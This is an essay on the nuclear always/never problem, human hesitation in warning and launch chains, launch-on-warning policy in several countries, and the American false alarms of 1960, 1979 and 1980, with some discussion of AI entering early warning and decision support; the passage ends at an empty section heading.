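# Human hesitation as a safeguard when high-stakes decisions are delegated to AI

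## What is the always/never problem, and where does human hesitation enter it?

Governments with nuclear weapons require that the weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use, even in the minutes after a surprise attack, and that nobody ever use them otherwise. Specialists call the conflict between these requirements the always/never problem, because a measure that serves one tends to weaken the other. The problem affects all of nuclear command and control, which consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures a state uses to order its nuclear weapons to fire or to keep them from firing.

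A warhead with a coded lock stays inert until someone enters a code that only the national leadership can release, so a thief who steals it cannot use it. But if an enemy's first missiles kill the leadership, or merely destroy the radio links out of the capital, the loyal crew cannot use it either. The political scientist Peter Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, warned US senators about systems that "fail impotent" in this way. This weakness can do harm even before a war starts, because an adversary who believes that a quick first strike would disable the arsenal has a reason to strike early in a crisis.

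Measures that favour "always" can weaken "never". In 1957 President Eisenhower authorised the armed forces to use nuclear weapons, under set conditions, when there was no time for a presidential decision. Feaver and Geers (2017) report in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that up to seven senior commanders held authority to launch between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Such orders allow the arsenal to be used even if Washington is destroyed. But a commander who may have to act alone must have everything needed to issue a valid order, and could therefore issue one without cause that nobody lower down would recognise as improper. Feaver and Geers add strict civilian control as a third demand, and some of the measures that secure it make "always" and "never" harder to reconcile.

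The phrase "always/never" comes from Feaver's book *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), which Feaver and Geers cite as its source. Scott Sagan credited Feaver with it a year later in *The Limits of Safety*, a study of accidents and the American nuclear forces. Milan reprints the passage in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. In it, Sagan concludes that politicians had asked the military commands to do the impossible. The two demands are much older than the phrase, and they have not been given equal weight. William Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Effort*, quotes Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, who judged that control of the most destructive weapons has leaned "much more strongly toward always". Blair pointed out that Minuteman missiles had no locking codes until 1977.

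American doctrine splits the always/never problem into positive control, which ensures that the forces can always carry out an order, and negative control, which ensures that nobody can use a weapon without the president's explicit authorisation (Peter Hays, *On the Precipice*, 2026). Even when both work, the country can start a nuclear war by mistake. This would happen if sensors gave a false alarm of an attack, the president believed it and ordered retaliation, and the crews obeyed.

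Locks and authentication codes don't protect against a false alarm, because nobody has forged or stolen anything. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, had such cases in mind when he urged planners to put more weight on avoiding "ill-informed or unwise employment" of the weapons, alongside accidents. Against a false alarm, the chain of command relies on the quality of its evidence and its people's willingness to doubt what they see. They act on that doubt by hesitating, which means delaying, demanding confirmation or refusing when a system or an order calls for action. Hesitation is also subject to the always/never problem, because the doubt that prevents a response to a false alarm can also lead to a missed attack, a real one that nobody recognises or answers in time.

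### From sensor to launch crew

The American chain is comparatively open to study, and Hays, a former space policy adviser at the Pentagon, reconstructs how it would respond to an imagined Russian first strike. An intercontinental missile may allow as little as 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and a missile launched from a submarine may allow only a few minutes.

Warning begins with infrared satellites, which register the heat of a launch, and ground radars, which search for the missiles. Software already does much of the sorting, but human operators still interpret the data, as Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. An operator can check for faulty equipment, mark a report as doubtful, or hold it briefly until more data come in. Every second this takes leaves less time for everyone later in the process.

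At the assessment centre, officers compare the reports with one another and with whatever else they know. Sensors can show that a rocket has launched, but whether it is part of an attack depends on the political and military situation, which Agahi warns that AI systems may fail to grasp. The officers discuss this in a threat conference, a scripted call over secure lines, and can decide not to refer the matter to a higher level.

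If they do take it higher, a missile attack conference brings in the senior command, including the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for the nuclear forces. The participants' job is to confirm the details of the launch and prepare the responses. A general on the call can also tell the president that the evidence is weak, or keep quiet about it.

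The US president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. A military aide carries the war plans and communications equipment, and the president confirms their identity with a code card and picks an option. The president can also pick none, or wait, without anyone's approval. The United States deliberately leaves adversaries unsure whether it would launch on warning, after the first detonations, or only after riding out the attack.

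The Pentagon's command centre then turns the order into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted code sent by several routes at once to crews in silos, submarines and bombers. Crew members check it against their own sealed codes, and no one can complete the procedure alone. The message contains an order but no evidence, so a crew that doubts it has very little to reason from. Procedures require crew members to reject a message that fails the check, but they can also refuse a valid one. The armed forces train people to refuse illegal orders, and Feaver wondered before the Senate whether the "button pushers" would all carry out a lawful one.

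The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) examines a June 2020 Strategic Command instruction that defines the reliability of command procedures as the probability that crews will receive a valid message and do everything necessary to commit the weapon. Under this definition, a crew's refusal to act lowers reliability just as a failed radio would.

Doubt therefore has more serious consequences, and is usually less well informed, as an order moves down the chain. A radar operator's question causes a delay of seconds. A missile crew's refusal removes weapons from a retaliation that may be entirely justified, while every other crew remains free to fire. Nobody can disable a missile once it has left its silo.

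### Delaying, asking, refusing

Delaying helps if events will soon settle the question, as they do when the missiles on a screen fail to arrive. Asking for confirmation is a form of delay whose value depends on where the answer comes from. A second display that draws on the same faulty computer adds only reassurance. Refusing requires no further information, so it can work when there is nothing more to learn, but it gives up the "always" half completely if the attack is real. In practice the three overlap. An officer who keeps asking for confirmation until time runs out has refused, even if the log doesn't record a refusal.

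People also take part in safeguards that involve no reluctance. American practice requires dual phenomenology, which means that a warning must rest on independent kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and radar. An officer who sees nothing on the radar and reports that the satellite was wrong has followed this rule, and a more obedient officer or a computer program would have done the same.

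Feaver's testimony distinguishes between hardware, the technology, such as coded locks; software, the rules for using it; and "wetware", the people who apply the rules, with their judgement and loyalties. Comparing two sensors is software even when a person does it. A lock that slows a launch is hardware, although Hays notes that its designers added the friction deliberately to leave room for human oversight. Hesitation itself is wetware. A rough way to identify it is to ask whether the outcome would change if the person were replaced by someone who followed the written procedure promptly and without misgivings. If it would not, the credit belongs to the procedure. Much of the argument over Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who reported a satellite warning as false in 1983, is about whether such a replacement would have changed the outcome.

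Feaver ranks wetware above the other two in importance, and says that every generation of strategic leaders has thought it foolhardy to take people out of the launch sequence, though the technology to do so has existed for decades. His endorsement of human judgement is qualified, because in his account people bring risks into the system as well as chances to reduce them. He most favours reforms that give leaders more time to deliberate without leaving the arsenal unusable in a crisis.

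### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a person's role in an automated system by its position relative to a "loop" of sensing and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it in time. With humans out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene. A person who hesitates and does nothing therefore stops the system if they are in the loop, but lets it go ahead if they are on the loop.

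Separately, systems differ in how much the AI itself does. It may only detect, like the software Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which by Agahi's account uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. It may advise, as decision-support systems do, by recommending an assessment or an action that a person can accept or reject. Hays imagines such tools predicting an adversary's reaction to a given American move and pointing out options that commanders might have missed. Or it may decide, so that its output triggers the action.

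AI that detects threats can easily end up advising operators too. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the Pentagon was seeking AI to reduce confusion in missile defence. According to InternetUA's *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Defense News report, the software must combine radar, satellite and intelligence data, display results within five seconds of new data arriving, and attach a level of confidence to its alerts. Its uses range from helping an analyst to feeding automated command processes. The project concerns missile defence, not nuclear launch, but an operator who has seconds to respond to an alert marked "high confidence" is receiving something very close to a recommendation.

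Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, considers an extreme case of this, in which software handles everything from the satellite data to a high-confidence recommendation for the national leader. The leader still decides, so there is a human in the loop, but the leader knows only what the software has supplied, and people tend to defer to computers. The chain no longer includes an operator who might suspect a fault or an officer who might decline to raise the alarm.

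Lin also argues that an AI fusing all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the American false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack. The cause was a training tape on a live computer, and a realistic tape supplies the same data as an attack, so somebody had to look outside the sensor data. The example is good, but it depends on what data the AI has; a system with access to the computer's own records might have found the tape. Agahi expects AI to help with this kind of checking by spotting faulty sensors and unreliable readings, and Hays thinks that clearer warning data could leave time for longer conferences with more people. If so, using AI to check the sensor data would give the people deciding how to respond more opportunity to hesitate.

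### AI in nuclear command today

Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide to launch. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, went further in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) and found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or its formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with the testimony of General Anthony Cotton, the head of Strategic Command, earlier the same year. Cotton told the Senate that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and spoke of opportunities to move towards adopting it in the nuclear systems architecture, with AI always subordinate to human authority.

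Accounts from 2026 differ in emphasis. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that nuclear uses of AI had lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some progress continued, for instance in the cybersecurity of nuclear command. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September, describes AI as already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise, for uses including intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support. Outsiders cannot determine how far this has gone. When Lin wrote in 2025, there was no public information on how any particular state used AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command.

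Much of the disagreement is about what counts as nuclear command. Shanahan lists five functions in American doctrine: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces after a decision. Political promises mostly concern the decision. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain has promised to maintain human political control of its own. Congress declared in the defence act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's order. AI is most likely to enter through monitoring and planning, and through the conventional intelligence systems that feed both. Shanahan warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information they receive from these sources.

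The United States, Britain and France went further in a joint 2022 United Nations working paper, which Shanahan quotes. They promised to maintain human control over all actions critical to "informing" a decision as well as executing it. Even so, Lin finds it unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early warning. In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* still described human launch authority as a broad political principle that states had yet to turn into operational safeguards.

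People therefore keep the final decision, while software is moving towards the earlier roles, where doubt is easiest to act on and best informed. Whether that is a loss depends on when reluctance itself prevented harm, rather than a second sensor, a sound procedure or luck. It also depends on whether people still hesitate when a machine supplies the warning, the advice or the decision.

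## Why would a state launch on warning?

A state that plans to launch on warning intends to fire when its sensors indicate an attack, before any enemy weapon has landed. Its planners fear that if they wait half an hour, they will have few missiles left or nobody left to order their use. By firing early, the state gives up the chance to discover a false alarm by waiting to see whether anything lands.

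Instead of launching on warning, a state could launch under attack, while warheads are still falling, or ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. During the Cold War, however, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified records. The "launch-under-attack option" in American war plans was therefore in effect a plan to launch on warning. Soviet planners used their equivalent of "launch under attack" for a slower response.

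### What planners feared

By the 1970s the United States kept about 1,000 Minuteman missiles in fixed silos. A silo can withstand a nuclear explosion some distance away, so the danger grew as Soviet missiles became more accurate. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, warned that within a year or two the Soviet Union could threaten most American silos with a fairly small part of its missile force. *Insuring Survivability* (1980), a paper on where to base the new MX missile, quotes Brown's conclusion that planners had to assume a surprise attack could destroy the whole land-based force.

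By a rough estimate, a small part of the Soviet missile force would be enough. An attacker would want to aim two warheads at each silo, from different missiles in case one failed. Attacking 1,000 silos would therefore take 2,000 warheads. The new version of the SS-18 carried ten warheads, so 200 of these missiles could threaten all 1,000 silos.

Medalia (1981), in *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability*, told members of Congress that many Americans believed a Soviet first strike could destroy perhaps 90 per cent of American land-based missiles. Sceptics thought this threat was only theoretical. Neither side had ever flown such missiles over the North Pole, where unmeasured variations in gravity and magnetism might push warheads off course. Each explosion would also disable or deflect other warheads nearby, an effect called fratricide, so thousands of warheads would have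 to arrive on a precise schedule in an attack that nobody could rehearse. The Air Force answered that two decades of measurements had made the errors manageable. Others argued that the sceptics had missed the point, because deterrence depends on what Soviet leaders think they could destroy. By that reasoning, a state may adopt launch on warning even if the attack it fears would fail.

Planners also feared that an attack would cut off the leadership and its communications. A mid-1981 Pentagon study, described by the National Security Archive, considered an attack by missiles from submarines near the coast. In its scenario, the first strikes on command centres and communications came 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface. US missiles might still be in their silos at that point, with no one able to order their launch.

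*Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) traces the policy partly to American targeting, so fear was not the only motive. From the early 1950s, planners gave priority to "time urgent" targets, meaning Soviet bombers, missiles and nuclear facilities that they wanted to destroy before the Soviet Union could use them. A commander with such targets has reason to fire early even if every American missile could survive an attack, because a late shot may hit an empty silo.

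### How the minutes run out

A strategic missile takes 15 to 30 minutes to reach its target, but one fired from a submarine close to the coast can take as little as seven, according to Pentagon testimony that Medalia cites.

The time between alarm and impact depends on the sensor. The American radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning of an attack by land-based missiles. Infrared satellites raised this to between 25 and 30 minutes in the early 1970s. The coastal radar system of the 1960s gave only three to seven minutes' warning of missiles launched from submarines. These figures come from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of documents on American false alarms.

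The missiles must be out of their silos and well clear before the enemy warheads arrive. In 1975 analysts at RAND, a research institute that works for the Air Force, estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision. Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas had allowed fifteen minutes just to carry out the order, with four to decode and transmit it and eleven for the crews to receive, check and execute it. The eleven minutes included a deliberate delay so that no crew would try to fire before all the others were ready. Bruce Blair, who served in a Minuteman crew at the time, told the National Security Archive that the crews needed three minutes at most.

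Subtracting RAND's seven minutes from a 30-minute flight leaves 23 minutes. Commander James Martin similarly told a government advisory committee in the early 1970s that a president would have about 20 minutes to decide on a launch. But by 1979 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, assumed the president would have three to seven minutes, according to a memoir by the former CIA director Robert Gates that the National Security Archive quotes. The other 15 minutes or so presumably pass before the president can choose, while officers assess the data and confer, and somebody finds the president, who may be asleep, and explains the options.

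Launching on warning was least practicable against a submarine attack, the kind most likely to kill the leaders. In 1981 the Pentagon analysts found no combination of systems and procedures that could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order within 3.5 minutes. They rated the chance of assured execution "extremely low".

### The American argument

At first, officials who considered launching on warning mostly opposed it. In 1960 the planning board of the National Security Council doubted that the United States should ever fire missiles, which can't be called back, solely on information from a warning system. Burr notes that the board instead wanted a reliable alarm to report actual hits. Robert McNamara, defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, preferred more missiles to quicker ones. A witness remembered him telling a general that the United States would never launch on warning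 while Kennedy was president, even if that required 10,000 Minuteman missiles.

In 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, called "fire on warning" the best military answer to one kind of Soviet attack, though politically unacceptable. The following year Nixon's staff wanted to dismiss the idea in public as "dangerous and irresponsible". They had good reason, because according to one briefing, half the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false. But the briefing also included a prediction that the new satellites might produce only one false alarm a year, which some people found encouraging. Even at that rate, someone would have to recognize about ten false alarms over a decade.

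In 1970, before becoming defense secretary, Brown argued that if the United States could launch on unambiguous warning, an attack on its silos would become "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition, because the attacker might hit empty silos. Medalia collected other arguments from supporters, who said that the necessary sensors and communications would cost several billion dollars, while new ways of basing missiles would cost tens of billions. They also argued that a large, coordinated retaliation would be harder to defend against than a disorganized one by surviving forces, and that a state confident of launching in time would have no need to strike first in a crisis.

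A 1978 Pentagon study agreed that a credible option to launch on warning might strengthen deterrence, but rejected it as a substitute for missiles that could survive an attack. According to the study, a president could decide within a few minutes, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." Defense Secretary Harold Brown nevertheless backed an option, and one using only Minuteman missiles entered the war plan on 1 October 1979. Planners expanded it during the 1980s to include bombers and submarines.

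William Odom, an army officer on Carter's White House staff, wanted the launch-on-warning option cancelled. Odom argued in a memorandum that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that the silos were under attack. The option was also aimed largely at Soviet silos that would already be empty, and its explosions would wreck many of the American warheads in any larger strike that followed. The memorandum probably went no further than Odom's boss. The point about empty silos is hard to answer, because much of the military reason for hurrying disappears if the missiles have already left.

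Blair argued that once launch on warning was part of war planning, it weakened an earlier safeguard, the need to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already struck. To make the option workable, planners have to shorten every step, script the conferences and drill the crews. Blair had practised launching on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, years before the option formally entered the plan, and recalled that "the whole force and command system were geared to this timing". *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (Lewis, 2007) reproduces a passage in which Blair described the result as "going to war by checklist". A president who wants to wait then has to go against a timetable that everyone else has rehearsed.

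Defenders replied that having an option does not oblige anyone to use it. Carter's 1980 directive on nuclear weapons kept options for launching on warning but stated that doing so was not American policy. Reagan's directive declared that the United States would not "rely on" launching on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but told planners to leave Moscow with "strong uncertainty" about how the United States would respond. Their reply fairly describes the president's legal position, but it doesn't address Blair's concern about the pressure on a president with five minutes to decide and a general on the phone.

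The United States deliberately left it uncertain whether it would launch on warning. At a National Security Council meeting in 1975, Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, saw no disadvantage in appearing irrational to the Soviet leadership. RAND's analysts likewise recommended developing the capability without announcing a policy. But even a vague threat has to be believable, and Medalia points out that Soviet belief would depend on whether the United States had the sensors, the procedures for passing on authority, and advance decisions about how many missiles to fire and at what targets. Those same preparations worried Blair, so a government cannot have the deterrent effect without most of the danger. Critics also feared that Soviet leaders, knowing that an American false alarm could destroy most of their missiles, might adopt the same policy, so that an error in either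 country's warning system could start a war.

The strongest evidence against needing the option is that submarines on patrol would survive an attack on the silos. Henry Kissinger told the 1975 meeting that the United States could answer such an attack with submarines and bombers. Supporters of land-based missiles replied that those missiles provided almost all of the country's ability to destroy hardened military targets quickly. The need to launch on warning therefore depends on the purpose of retaliation. Waiting may defeat that purpose if retaliation must destroy silos and bases within the hour. But a president who hesitates would lose only part of the arsenal and could still retaliate, which is enough if retaliation only has to be terrible enough to deter. The RAND analysts similarly concluded that saving the silo missiles did not justify "such an awesome commitment".

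### The Soviet decision to wait

Soviet planners had less time than the Americans and drew the opposite conclusion. They considered launching on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs their reasoning, largely from memoirs, interviews and the work of insiders. Rival missile designers were then arguing for different strategies in a dispute known as the "small civil war". A government commission settled it by recommending that the country ride out an attack and then retaliate.

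Geography was one reason. Unlike the United States, the Soviet Union had no forward radars, and the radars it did have would detect incoming missiles too late for the leadership to make a decision. Later, satellites could independently confirm an attack, but they added little warning time. Soviet planners also thought they could wait, because American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos.

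Soviet planners also needed less from their surviving missiles. Their force was meant to guarantee retaliation against a fairly small set of targets, and it did not have to hit American silos before the missiles inside were launched. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The planners considered that enough, although the expected losses were nearly as bad as the 90 per cent loss of silo missiles that American planners saw as an emergency.

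The command system that followed from this decision separated getting ready from firing. In peacetime the Soviet forces were physically incapable of carrying out a launch order. As Podvig describes it, an attack warning would have set off this sequence:

1. The early-warning system generated an alarm and graded it, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Command centres above it assessed the alarm, though some alarms may have gone up the chain automatically.
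2. The duty officer at the General Staff called the leadership on a dedicated secure network. The call probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, and the General Secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone.
3. If they agreed, they sent the preliminary command from portable terminals. This made it physically possible to transmit a launch order, without being one.
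4. The General Staff waited for positive confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leadership could then order a launch, or decide not to. It might have let a single missile, or even a single detonation, go unanswered as an accident.

Waiting for explosions exposes the leadership to the danger that American planners feared, of dying before giving the order. The preliminary command therefore also authorised a reserve command post to issue the launch order, provided that its staff confirmed nuclear explosions and had lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff. (Perimeter, a system of rockets that could carry the order directly to the silos, was one way of delivering it.)

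In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began moving from riding out an attack to launching under attack, which meant the leadership would still wait for the first detonations but not for the attack to end. It hardened its forces so that a missile could leave its silo even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos.

Blair disagreed with this history, arguing that launch on warning became central to Soviet planning as the warning systems improved. Some evidence seems to support him. In 1969 a senior Soviet specialist on America told a member of Kissinger's staff that neither side would wait if it received warning of an attack. Later in the decade American intelligence reported that up to 70 per cent of Soviet land-based missiles could launch in about three minutes. But a fast launch is also consistent with a policy of waiting until a strike has landed. In correspondence with the National Security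 Archive, Podvig explained a similar figure as a pause of 90 seconds after withstanding a nuclear strike, followed by a launch cycle of 60 seconds. He concedes that the system technically allowed a launch on warning alone. The account of a force built to wait is still more convincing, because it explains the preliminary command, which a state planning to fire at the first alarm would hardly need.

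Soviet leaders still had to send the preliminary command before warheads reached Moscow, so an officer who delayed passing on a warning could do real harm. But they could send the command on doubtful evidence without starting a war, and if the alarm was false, the absence of explosions would reveal it. A general could therefore recommend the command while still unsure whether the attack was real. Sending it did carry some risk, since it removed a physical barrier and gave conditional authority to people in a reserve post. Under the American option, the president had to weigh any doubts and make an irrevocable decision in the same few minutes. A president who was still unsure when the warheads arrived had, in effect, decided against using the option.

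### Postures today and the argument over alert

Russia's published doctrine now allows for launching on warning. In 2020, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking it or its allies. In 2024, it extended this to a massive launch of "air and space attack means", which covers aircraft as well as missiles. Podvig reads both versions as clear statements that Russia could launch on sensor data alone, but doubts that they describe its preferred plan. They may serve to keep an attacker guessing, much as Reagan's directive did. The geography that ruled out a quick decision in the 1970s also has not changed.

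The United States has kept the ability to launch promptly under every president since Carter. Recent changes have concerned the choice of strikes. In August 2026, *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reported a shift in planning. The following month, *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) quoted the Pentagon official Elbridge Colby as saying that the department was increasing the president's nuclear options. More options may allow a more restrained reply, but they would also give a president more to consider in the same few minutes.

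China long planned to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate with a small force. This decade, the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress have described a move towards launching on warning, under the name "early warning counterstrike", supported by new silos, radars and satellites. China also promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Launching on warning is consistent with that promise if the warning is true, but launching on a false alarm would break it unintentionally.

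Critics of high alert want to "de-alert" missiles by building in a physical delay before launch. As a candidate in 2000, George W. Bush called the capacity to launch within minutes of warning an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation". Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launching under attack. Neither changed the posture as president, possibly to avoid a fight with the Pentagon. The law was also an obstacle. Burr noted in 2001 that defence legislation had, since 1996, barred the executive from de-alerting the missile force on its own authority.

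Part of the dispute is over the phrase "hair-trigger alert". In 2007 Blair and an American ambassador, Christina Rocca, disagreed publicly over whether it described the forces. Lewis doubted that the phrase was helpful, since American policy is not to rely on launching on warning, but thought Blair was right to worry about how commanders would perform under great duress. The phrase doesn't distinguish the danger of an unauthorised launch from that of a false alarm, though locks and codes reduce only the first.

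A more substantial objection is that de-alerted missiles could make a crisis worse. If both sides began restoring their forces to readiness, each might fear that the other would finish first, and the slower side's missiles would be tempting targets. To avoid this, Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, urged the two presidents in *Stabilizing Decisions* (2015) to jointly abandon launch on warning and stop rehearsing it. Their missiles would stay as ready as they are now, so neither side would need to rush to restore them in a crisis. Neither could verify the other's promise, but it would change what crews and commanders practise, which was largely what Blair objected to.

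Physical delays need checking too. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Secretary of the Air Force assured President Kennedy that, because of safety conditions, the first Minuteman missiles in Montana would take hours to launch. But the National Security Archive notes that crews could have launched them immediately.

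## What stopped the American false alarms of 1960, 1979 and 1980?

During the American false alarms of 1960, 1979 and 1980, officers worked out in time that no attack was under way, so no president had to make a decision. In 1979 and 1980 they did so mainly by checking satellite and radar data, which showed no sign of an attack. Reluctance to act played a smaller part than suggested by "human safeguards", the phrase Defense Secretary Harold Brown used to reassure President Carter.

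### The moon over Norway

On 5 October 1960 a new early-warning radar in Greenland reported dozens of Soviet missiles to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses warnings of attack. The radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* cites the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, as saying that NORAD went to its maximum alert level. The National Security Archive reports only that people quickly understood that the warning was false. Neither account explains who understood this or how.

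The 1960 alarm differed from the later ones because the radar had detected a real object, the moon, and the warning satellites that might have contradicted the radar did not yet exist. Somebody had to recognise the echoes as the moon's or wait about 15 minutes to see whether missiles arrived. In a White House note to Carter, *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) wrote that the warning system had produced seven false alarms since 1960, and that the NORAD commander's "assessed confidence" in the data was "no" every time. The 1960 alarm is presumably one of the seven.

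### Test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass Soviet attack. The count reached 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, and the same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon's command centre. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the pattern as that of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

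NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was not real, and the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, one level below the missile attack conference that brings in the president. Most alarms end at an even lower level, the missile display conference, which involves only the duty officers at the command posts.

Brown later explained the episode to Carter in a memorandum that Odom (1979) forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that NORAD's display did not match their other information, which included some sensor data sent directly to their posts rather than through NORAD's computer. The infrared satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected none. The conference concluded in less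 than six minutes that the threat was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time from the first display to NORAD's formal assessment at eight minutes.

By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, the latter without the president. Accounts differ on how the nuclear forces responded. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. The New York Times reported a "low level alert" at missile bases, according to Gulf News. Brown told Carter in his memorandum that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert of any nuclear force. Brown was better placed to know than Kimball or the Times, but he also had more reason to be reassuring.

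Carter wrote on the memorandum that the alarm "should have been reported to me immediately". According to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, a State Department collection of documents, Brzezinski's deputy David Aaron called Brown's explanation an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" from which nobody could work out what had happened. Engineers had been testing software with a simulated attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live display, so the usual story that someone loaded a training tape into the wrong computer is too simple. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that attempts to reproduce the fault had failed, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

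### The 46-cent chip

The false alarms of June 1980 came from messages that NORAD constantly sent the other command posts to show that its communication lines were open. The messages had the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. On 28 May, this made the screen at Strategic Air Command show 2,020 missiles for six seconds, but nobody moved any forces.

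The longest alarm came six days later. Podvig reconstructed it in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) from documents that conflict in places, so some of the times are approximate.

| 3 June, Eastern time | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 02:25 | Strategic Air Command: 2 missiles from submarines, then 200 | Its officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
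| 02:27 | | Bomber and tanker crews went to their aircraft and started engines |
| 02:28–02:29 | The screen cleared | NORAD reported all clear; crews shut down engines but stayed aboard |
| 02:31 | Strategic Air Command: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 02:37 | Pentagon: 200 missiles from submarines | |
| 02:39 | Pentagon, shortly afterwards: 220 land-based missiles, all of which had "already impacted" | The duty officer convened a missile display conference |
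| 02:49 | | The duty officer raised it to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | | The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 02:54 | | NORAD formally reported no confidence in the warning |
| 02:57–02:58 | | The conference ended, then the bomber alert |

A Pentagon screen showed that 220 missiles had already landed, which the officers there had good reason to doubt because they were unharmed. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated for the Senate and found, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Brown wrote in his memorandum of 7 June, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), that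 sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output. The duty officers therefore knew from the start that the alarm was probably false.

NORAD's screens never showed the false missiles, because its data travelled by another route. That helped its officers give the right answer. But they had no display of what their equipment was sending to everyone else, so they could tell callers that they saw no attack but couldn't explain why the callers saw one.

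Strategic Air Command's bomber crews started their engines before anyone had finished checking the warning. The duty officer had instructions to alert them on any indication of attack, because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape. Starting the engines is easy to reverse and does not send the aircraft towards a target. The president's airborne command post also taxied into position, but by then the missiles had vanished from the Pentagon's screens and an officer told its crew to hold. The Pacific Command's aircraft took off after NORAD had judged the warning false and, according to the National Security Archive, stayed up for several hours.

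The false alarm recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD gave its formal "no" within four minutes, and the alarm never got beyond a missile display conference. The chip is still not a complete explanation because, as Podvig points out, stray twos cannot quite account for a display of six missiles, or for the 9,000 that one post saw on 28 May. Brown told Carter in July that the suspected circuit could not be made to fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

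### The call to Brzezinski

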